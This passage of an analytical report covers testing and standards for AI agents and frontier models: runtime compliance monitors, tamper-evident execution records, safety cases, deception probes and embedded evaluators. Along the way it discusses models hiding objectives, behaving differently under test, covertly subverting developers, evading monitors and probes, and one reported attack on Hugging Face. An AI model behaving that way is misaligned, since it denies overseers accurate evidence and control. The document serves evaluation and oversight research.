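Precise rules can still leave gaps or conflict. A £500 payment to a new payee, with nothing else unusual about it, fits none of the three rules. If the same payment goes to a known payee but is made from an unexpected location, it fits both "allow" and "ask a person". Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may deal with these cases. The validator's published checks include whether required sections are present, dates are in order and every rule has a permitted effect. They do not include a search for gaps or conflicts. A solver like the one Huang and colleagues used on their security rules could look for both.

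The validator also requires each card to refer to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. These references help an auditor find the relevant rule, but they don't show that the rule satisfies the law.

Mavračić expects either the agent or a separate gateway to apply the card. The choice matters because a model given the rules as instructions may misinterpret them or fail to follow them, while a gateway applies them whatever the model does. Mavračić leaves it to future work to translate the cards into languages that existing enforcement software can run.

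### C-Trace: data protection rules over a whole conversation

Some legal rules depend on what happened earlier. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace for four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law:

- A company that relies on consent must obtain it before it uses the data.
- It may use data only for purposes it has declared.
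- It may use only the data that a purpose requires.
- After a person has had their data erased, the agent may not disclose them.

C-Trace keeps a trace, an ordered list of everything that happens in a session. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data involved, such as an email address or date of birth, and with the purposes the event serves. Each principle is a predicate, a statement about the trace that is either true or false. The one for consent is, in plain notation:

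For every event *i* that uses personal data and every purpose *p* of that event, either *p* is exempt from consent or an event *j* < *i* records consent to *p*.

Suppose a shop's agent tries to send a marketing email. The monitor searches the earlier events for consent to marketing and blocks the email if it finds none. Only the shop's own consent system can create such an event, so nothing written in the chat counts as consent. However, the predicate remains true after a customer withdraws consent, which the GDPR allows at any time. A better version would require the latest consent event for *p* to be a grant.

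The team tested C-Trace on four agents: a shop assistant, an airline assistant, an assistant with access to medical records, and one that checks the identity of new bank customers. For each agent, the team ran 400 dialogues designed to produce violations and 100 lawful ones. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, configured to carry out every request so that the results would reflect only the monitor.

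With perfect labels, C-Trace caught every violation and refused nothing lawful. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program that counted violations used the same trace and policy as the monitor. The result shows that the logic works, but a real monitor has to recognise personal data in ordinary language and will make mistakes. The team therefore removed correct labels at random to see how many violations the monitor would miss, and separately added wrong labels to see how many lawful dialogues it would disrupt. The ranges cover the four agents and, for missed violations, the four principles:

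| Share of labels affected | Violations missed | Lawful dialogues with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 0–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 0–60% | 0–54% |

At 10%, C-Trace still caught at least 88% of each kind of violation. The zeros in the middle column are partly misleading because most of them are for the rule on declared purposes, and the team did not disturb the purpose labels.

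Access to the session's history made a large difference. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in one message at a time, stopped many cases of excessive data collection but hardly any violations of consent. In the shop, 98% of the dialogues aimed at consent still ended in a violation with Presidio, compared with 100% without a filter. A simpler keyword filter refused something in nearly every lawful dialogue at the bank, because checking a customer's identity requires the kind of data the filter blocks.

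Kahani and colleagues also wrote the same rules in two other formal languages, one of them meant for auditors. The versions agreed on every trace the team compared, so an auditor could rerun the checks on a stored trace and expect the same verdicts. Agreement about the law was weaker. A language model that read the text of the GDPR and judged 251 of the violations agreed with the team on 88% of them, but on only 71% of those about consent. The team attributes this to ambiguity about when consent is necessary, which better labelling would not remove.

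### Records that a third party can check

C-Trace's log belongs to the company that runs the agent, so an outsider has to trust that nobody has edited it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), from the company AlphaBitCore, describes a system with more reliable records. A file called a contract sets what the agent may do, on whose behalf and until when. The model only proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses each one and signs its decision, a separate component carries out the permitted actions, and a recorder signs every event and links it to the previous one by a hash.

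Anyone with the records and the public keys can then run a validator, which checks that the records are well formed and that five conditions hold:

1. A valid contract authorised the run.
2. The gateway permitted every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the permission.
3. No effect followed from a refused action.
4. The signatures and hash links are intact.
5. The recorded software versions, settings and inputs match their hashes.

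If everything is in order, the system issues a signed certificate. In a prototype on one computer, the extra steps took about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which lengthened a very short task by 66% but a batch of 50 parallel tasks by only 4%. In 10,000 trials of each kind of fault, the validator rejected every record that Rhodes and Kang had altered and every action that had bypassed the gateway. They point out that the design guarantees this result, so the trials confirm that the software works but not that it would withstand an attacker.

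The most serious threat is an action that never enters the records. If somebody obtains the password to the customer database and changes an entry directly, the remaining records will still pass all five checks. The system prevents this only if the component that carries out actions is the only one that has such passwords. The company also must not control the signing keys, or it could write and sign false records.

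Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a valid certificate doesn't show that the contract was a good one. If the contract permits a harmful action, an agent can take that action and still produce a valid certificate.

### What a test suite for an agent standard contains

If different companies' agents and monitors are to exchange records, a standard has to define those records, and tests have to show that each company's software follows it. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, published a draft with the beginnings of such tests. CHAP comes from the company Brightbeam AI and defines messages for work that people and agents share, such as assigning a task, approving a draft or changing it and giving a reason. It has three conformance levels:

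| Level | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Handle messages, participants, tasks, errors and an append-only log |
| Recommended | Also support human review and trial modes, with stronger validation, robust storage, written operating procedures and tested recovery |
| Full (planned) | Support every method, anchor its log with an outside service, and pass the published tests together with a second, independent implementation |

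The test suite includes schemas, which define the fields of each message, and test vectors like those used for cryptographic algorithms. Two programs may write the same message with its fields in different orders, which would give different hashes, so CHAP prescribes a standard order. A test vector can check that a program produces the expected hash. A test harness runs the vectors and compares the results. Negative tests check that software rejects invalid input, such as an approval from someone who is not a reviewer.

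Shahid and colleagues list the negative tests and the tests for optional features among the unfinished parts. The lack of finished negative tests is a significant gap because software that accepted every message would do well on tests that contain only valid ones. Two implementations, in different programming languages, pass the existing tests for all 39 methods. But both are in Brightbeam's repository, so they could share a misreading of the specification. Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to write a third implementation.

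Companies assess themselves, and may claim a level only for methods they have implemented and tested. Some conditions of the Recommended level, such as written operating procedures, need a human assessor. The paper describes the draft as "not yet sufficient for a normative conformance claim", so a company whose software passes the tests today can report that result but cannot claim conformance to a finished standard.

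The draft also leaves a legal problem open. CHAP's log is append-only, but the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. A company that stores a customer's address in the log cannot delete it without breaking the chain of hashes. The draft recommends storing sensitive content elsewhere and putting only a reference or hash in the log, but it does not settle how to meet both requirements.

Even a complete test suite would check only the record of a human review. It could show that a named person approved a draft at 14:03, but not that the person read it.

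### NIST's work on agents

No official conformance test for AI agents was known as of early December 2026. In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out a three-part programme: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. NIST has also proposed guidelines that adapt its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents.

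NIST published more documents in the autumn, by which time it had begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. One is to validate and secure monitors, and a shared test suite would give companies a consistent way to do that. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second part of a blog series on agents' identity and permissions.

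In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The classification is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Testers need one because two laboratories cannot compare results if they use the same term for different attacks. However, a vocabulary does not include a test procedure or a pass mark.

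### Actions and purposes

A monitor that checks runtime rules can observe what an agent does but not why. C-Trace has this problem even though one of its predicates concerns purposes. The company's policy assigns a purpose to each tool, and the monitor adds any purpose that a request mentions. In the shop, the tool for notifying customers counts as support. If the agent added an advertisement to a delivery notice and nobody had mentioned marketing, the monitor would still treat the message as support.

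Many legal duties concern actions rather than motives. A bank must not pay a person under sanctions, whatever its agent was trying to achieve. If the law requires a person to approve an action, the agent needs that approval even if its motive is good. Companies already control employees this way. A spending limit on a company card works without anyone knowing why the employee wants to buy something.

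Companies can also redesign tools so that an agent must take different actions for different purposes. The shop could restrict its support tool to fixed templates for deliveries and refunds, so that the agent couldn't use it to send an advertisement. The agent would then have to send any marketing through the marketing tool, where the monitor checks for consent.

This reply is convincing for payments, access and approvals, but weaker where permitted actions add up to something the company would not accept. An agent with a hidden objective could favour one approved vendor in hundreds of small orders that each satisfy every rule. A monitor could raise an alarm when one vendor receives 90% of the orders, but a person would still have to check whether that vendor was the cheapest.

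## Safety claims about frontier models

A runtime monitor checks an agent's actions one at a time. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, also make much broader claims. They may claim that a model could not help a novice build a biological weapon, or that it has no hidden objective (a goal it conceals from its developer). Many people could die if such a claim is wrong, but no test for these claims is as dependable as a known-answer test is for encryption. The laws on frontier models rely largely on developers to choose thresholds and write justifications.

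### Who sets the threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties, but signing is voluntary and following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the work on its safety chapter.

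For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code normally defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also adds a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk", in case its tests underestimated the model. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and may proceed only if it is. The company chooses the tiers, the margin and the tests, and has to justify its choices.

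Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where a model raises novices' scores on a test of laboratory planning by 20 percentage points. Two laboratories could both measure this. But the company could equally have chosen 10 points or 40, and the Code gives an outsider no figure to compare the company's choice with.

The company sends its framework, without redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, it also sends a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. Some of the reporting rules are concrete enough for a program to check. For example, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples show readers what the test was like, but they are a weak check on the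 score. If the company had scored 5% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would contain no error about 77% of the time.

After release, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and evaluation results. In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation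 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risks within a company. An assessor could work through that checklist, but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it covers the organisation rather than the model.

California's SB 53, from September 2025, is the first US state law specifically for frontier AI. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up reporting of critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protection. The framework must describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers are legally bound by what they publish, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepted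 that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

Both laws therefore lead back to the companies' frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, nine of which had capability thresholds in December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. These were some of the thresholds for biological weapons:

| Company | What the model would have to do |
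|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| OpenAI | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources "uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Give "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a new threat or a moderately skilled person working on a known one |

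A company can investigate such a threshold with an uplift trial, in which one group of novices uses the internet and another also uses the model. Suppose the first group scores 40% on a planning exercise and the second scores 52%. A larger trial would measure the 12-point difference more precisely, but it could not establish whether 12 points is "significant" or "meaningful". Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative and defends them as flexible while the science is still developing. xAI and Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks.

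A numerical result does not always settle a safety claim either. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version of the report, in which the company thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With results this close, the verdict depends on which indicator the company uses and how large a margin it allows.

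### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. The developer supplies evidence for each smaller claim and explains why the evidence supports it. The Code requires much the same content in its model reports but does not call it a safety case.

OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for models in training. To complement them, it has asked Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine. The first column below lists these claims, in which "subversion" means covertly working against developers. The other two columns are illustrative.

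| Claim | Possible evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | A reward for bad behaviour that reviewers overlooked |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Evaluations and red-teaming | A model that recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs and alerts | Uses that the monitors do not cover |
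| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on known examples | Reasoning that the model does not write down |

The third claim depends on the fourth, since a lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. Suppose a model attempts subversion in a fraction *p* of sessions and the monitors detect each attempt with probability *d*. The probability of no alert in *n* sessions is then (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, so the 3/*n* bound for a clean test becomes 3/(*dn*). After 30,000 sessions without an alert, the upper bound on *p* is 0.01% if the monitors catch every attempt and 0.1% if they catch one in ten, but there is no bound if they catch none.

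A safety case helps critics find the weakest step, but it does not include a pass mark, so two assessors may read the same argument and disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough. They are likely to disagree most about *d*, because a model that is trying to avoid detection can influence it.

### Can behavioural tests show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural evidence can establish that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Such evidence, which includes benchmarks and red-teaming, comes only from a model's outputs. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, from earlier work with OpenAI, that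 models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested.

Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, and their paper has no statement of competing interests. A statement would have been useful because they recommend more evidence from inside models, which would benefit any company that sells tools for gathering it.

The argument against treating a clean test as proof is convincing, but a clean test can still be useful evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If testing would expose such an objective half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%, since 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) is 0.053. If testing would expose it only 1% of the time, the chance stays at 9.9%. The dispute is therefore about how well current models can hide their objectives. Researchers can study this by training models with known hidden behaviours and counting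 how often testers find them, although a model that develops an objective by itself may hide it differently.

Seth and Sankarapu also try to measure how far the rules have outrun the tests. They use five levels of access to a model, taken from earlier work by Casper and colleagues:

1. Behavioural access allows a verifier to question the model and read its answers.
2. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents about the model.
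3. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the numbers the model computes while it processes a text.
4. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the training process.
5. State-embedded access belongs to government bodies with legal powers of inspection.

For each rule, *A* is the level implicit in the accepted evidence, and *V* is the level that independent verifiers can reach. The audit gap is how far *V* falls below *A*. A rule is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if no access deployed at scale could close it.

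The pair coded 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and the companies' own frameworks. The three coded red are the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that preceded SB 53. (The paper refers to four red rows, but it counts SB 1047 twice.) Sixteen are amber, Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, and a UN resolution has no code.

The paper acknowledges that several steps in its coding are subjective. One is inferring what each text assumes. The paper infers from SB 53 that developers must be able to show the absence of hidden objectives, but the clause on thresholds only requires them to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities. Another is judging what access verifiers can normally obtain, which the paper bases on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before any evaluators had moved into the companies' offices. Only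 four of the 21 instruments were checked against the original legal text, and at least one detail is wrong, since the paper says SB 53 dropped civil penalties but the law contains them.

The colours also do not follow from the definition. According to the paper's table, eight amber instruments, including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the OECD's AI recommendation, assume only behavioural access. Verifiers already have that, so *V* equals *A* and they should be green. The colours seem to reflect the strongest safety claim the paper links to each instrument, not the access its evidence assumes. The count is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap is, though the argument about concealment does not depend on the count.

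Seth and Sankarapu limit their thesis to claims with severe consequences. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, robustness to specified changes or the presence of a capability. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test has shown that it can, but a failure is inconclusive because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. They also accept that many regulators deliberately ask for well-documented processes because they know full verification is unattainable. On that view, the gap in verification is partly a choice, and lawmakers err only if they treat the documents as proof of safety.

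### A deception detector and its false alarms

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose that providers add evidence from inside the model, which a verifier would reproduce in an enclave like those used for attested audits. There would be three kinds:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, called activations, and predicts whether a concept such as deception is present.
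- Activation patching replaces some of these numbers to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set minimum results in advance, and the verifier would have to publish the outcome even if the evidence could not be reproduced. This is close to a complete test method with an acceptance criterion. But the pilot covers only claims that a verifier can settle with a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective motivated the pilot, but it does not appear to fit that form and may be left out.

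The most impressive result they cite comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. As Seth and Sankarapu report it, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. These rates sound good enough for routine use, but their value depends on how common deception is. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive and the probe reads 100,000 responses:

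| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 to 99 | 999 | 1,094 to 1,098 |

About nine in ten of the probe's flags are false. If one response in ten were deceptive, only about one flag in twelve would be false. A test set with many deceptive examples can therefore make a probe look more reliable than it would be in use.

The probe could still save a great deal of work, because a reviewer would read about 1,100 responses instead of 100,000 and find nearly all the deceptive ones. It is much less useful for showing that a model never deceives. An honest model would produce about 1,000 flags, only about 95 fewer than the model in the example. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the honest model would produce 1,100 flags, slightly more than the deceptive model produces at 1%. To use the number of flags as evidence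 that a model never deceives, a verifier would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely for the kind of text the model handles in use.

The proposed minimum for probes, an AUROC of 0.95, does not deal with this problem. It means that a randomly chosen deceptive response outscores a randomly chosen honest one 95% of the time, whether deception is common or rare. A provider could also train a model to satisfy the probe, which is one reason the proposal calls for three kinds of evidence that agree.

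Other support for looking inside models comes from a contest in which teams searched for an objective researchers had hidden in a model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internals, clearly outperformed a team without them. But that team also lacked access to the data, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

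Without a decisive test, companies have started to let outsiders observe more of their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model may already have caused harm inside the company, and because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

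On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should see it and share reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the reports.

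A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. The terms for three of these arrangements differ considerably:

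| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| What the company may have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
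| Other limits on publication | – | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The limits have already affected what the public can learn. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible and may even be about safety, but readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers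 at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

The rule on internal models is more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If they found that model to be deceptive, Transluce could not publish the result, even though Apollo argues for embedded evaluators partly because of the danger from such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

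Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

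Even with unlimited access, an embedded assessment would not be a test method. Six experts may notice a problem that no benchmark covers, but another team could draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

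Embedded assessors could make a company's own tests easier to trust. Suppose a company stops a release because the model failed its internal safety tests. Outsiders would not know the pass mark, how far below it the model fell, or whether an earlier model would have failed the same tests. If the company had set the tests and pass mark in advance and given them to an embedded assessor, the assessor could confirm the failure and check whether the next model has to meet the same pass mark.

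## Why standards leave out the test

An embedded assessor can confirm that a company kept to its pass mark, but the company chose the mark. Providers also choose their own accuracy limits under EN 18286 and their own risk tiers under the EU's code of practice. Standards and laws may leave these choices open for at least five reasons. Several can apply at once, and each fits some cases much better than others.

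### One standard for every sector

A standard that covers all kinds of AI cannot set one acceptable error rate. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. AI is also usually one component of a larger system. For example, a program that predicts machine breakdowns does little harm by itself. The risk depends on how operators interpret its warnings and whether they start ignoring them after false alarms.

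Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. The general standard would describe types of test and the records to keep, and a profile for each sector would add metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. A profile for hospital triage could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system identifies) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A profile for railways could use the same types of test with different thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for robustness.

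A complete test is easier to write when its subject is narrow. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the test must exceed.

Standards are written to apply across sectors, which is a better explanation for their missing thresholds than for their missing test methods. A tester in any sector can alter a log and check whether the system detects the change, yet the European draft on logging has no clause headed as a test method. New York City's law also counts against this explanation, because it covers only employment decisions and prescribes a formula but sets no minimum impact ratio. Sector profiles could include thresholds,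 but somebody would still have to decide what they should be.

### Test methods that are still changing

Standards bodies usually build on tests that different laboratories can already run with consistent results. According to Bisconti and Galisai, AI has few such tests. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in the score, and frequent updates make old results obsolete. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor.

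Pouget and Zuhdi also use this problem to explain why AI standards concentrate on processes. Engineers can divide conventional software into simple parts, check each part and then check the combination. They cannot do this with most machine-learning systems, so many standards deal with governance, transparency and human control instead.

This explanation is most convincing for frontier models, since nobody has a reliable test for a hidden objective. It also fits the Infineon chips, where the standard required unpredictable keys but assessors had no adequate test for them. It is less convincing for ordinary accuracy. Medical tests also make mistakes, but the Commission could still write a specification for them because a standard can limit error rates.

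Bisconti and Galisai extend this idea to models whose outputs vary. They define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, so two runs need not produce identical outputs. Their procedure has three main steps:

1. The laboratory takes a baseline measurement with fixed software versions and fixed seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices.
2. It repeats the measurement under controlled changes that resemble real use.
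3. It reports the result with a confidence interval and states how much the result varied between runs and between hardware configurations.

Suppose a laboratory runs a hiring system 20 times on the same applications. The shortlist changes slightly each time, but its agreement with experienced recruiters stays between 84% and 86%. A second laboratory that gets similar figures can confirm that the system meets an 80% minimum, even if no two shortlists match. If agreement ranged from 74% to 91%, whether the system passed would depend on which run the provider reported.

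The new definition removes one technical obstacle, but someone still has to decide how much variation is tolerable. A stable result can also be worthless, such as the accuracy score of a credit program that approves every applicant.

### Lawyers, engineers and the provider

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article from June 2026, blames a gap between engineers and lawyers. Engineers think about how systems fail and how to measure risk, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what rights people have to challenge a decision. Few people know both fields well, and questions that involve both remain unanswered. For example, the AI Act requires both human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not specify what a provider should do if people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate version of its system.

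The provider then answers such questions itself, because it is closest to the system. If someone later sues, the provider's documents may be the only detailed account of what the law required. Just Security proposes that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together instead of reviewing each other's finished text.

Two of the cases show signs of this gap. The AI Act classifies adversarial examples differently than researchers do, and in the C-Trace study there was less agreement about the law on consent.

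A shared vocabulary does not guarantee a pass mark. Just Security praises the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection for joining the two fields, yet New York City adopted their ratio but not their threshold. In Europe, the European Commission has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, whose tasks include explaining the law. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, so the drafters have known about this problem for a long time.

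Just Security is more convincing about the consequences. It cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. It argues that a published limit on errors would have forced a correction sooner. That is plausible only if someone had measured the errors and acted on them. New York City had a fixed formula, but its enforcement agency still missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found.

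### Consensus and loose wording

CEN and CENELEC write standards by consensus, so a company that dislikes a proposed threshold may be able to keep it out by preventing agreement, without having to win support for a better one. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg noted that a working group can settle a dispute by dropping the disputed material. Just Security argues that companies have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complains that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting.

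The Commission disputes this. It cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the survey only counts people, and under consensus a determined minority can have a great deal of influence. It also leaves out the international committees whose work JTC 21 uses. The European logging draft, for example, takes much of its technical content from an international one. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that industry is the largest group in ISO and that consumer associations have no official right to take part in its work.

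Companies do not always gain from vague wording. According to the Commission, they use harmonised standards because they want legal certainty, and a small company without a legal department may well prefer a number to the word "appropriate". Thresholds are also missing from texts that no standards committee wrote, including California's SB 53 and New York City's law. Consensus can therefore explain only part of the pattern. It is hard to establish how much it explains in JTC 21, because the minutes of the committee's meetings are not public.

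Delay may make the problem worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A national body that asks for a missing test during the enquiry could then see the standard published without it.

### Leaving the test out on purpose

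The omission may also be deliberate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare rules that prescribe a technology, rules that set a result, and rules that require companies to analyse and manage their own risks. They argue that the last approach suits industries in which companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the results. An inspector who cannot test every product can still check that a company has looked for hazards and acted on what it found.

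Much of AI fits this description. EN 18286 applies the same duties to a credit score and a fall detector, and the companies' frontier safety frameworks deal with dangers that nobody has measured well. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds. But the theory does not justify leaving out tests for things that are easy to measure, such as whether a log has missing records.

The Commission meant the standards for high-risk systems to include tests. It reviews drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, under which tests should be reproducible and the text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an understandable exception because the article it supports is about the provider's organisation. The Commission has not yet received the tests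 it wanted for accuracy and robustness.

Under the same checklist, drafters should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, which may have discouraged them from choosing thresholds. A maximum error rate is arguably an interpretation of "an appropriate level of accuracy". Drafters may therefore exceed their role by including one, but if they omit it, the provider has to choose the rate.

### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

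Better test methods would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a government uses a system to check 500,000 families for benefit fraud, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 5,000 families. A stricter setting might reduce that to 500 but miss far more fraud. A laboratory can measure both settings accurately, but it has no technical reason to prefer one.

Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards should not make such choices where fundamental rights are at stake. In their view, a fairness threshold would amount to "a threshold for the level of discrimination that may be accepted", and companies could use it to call their systems fair enough and stop improving them. They would let standards define and compare measures, and leave it to regulators and judges to decide which measure and result are acceptable in a particular case.

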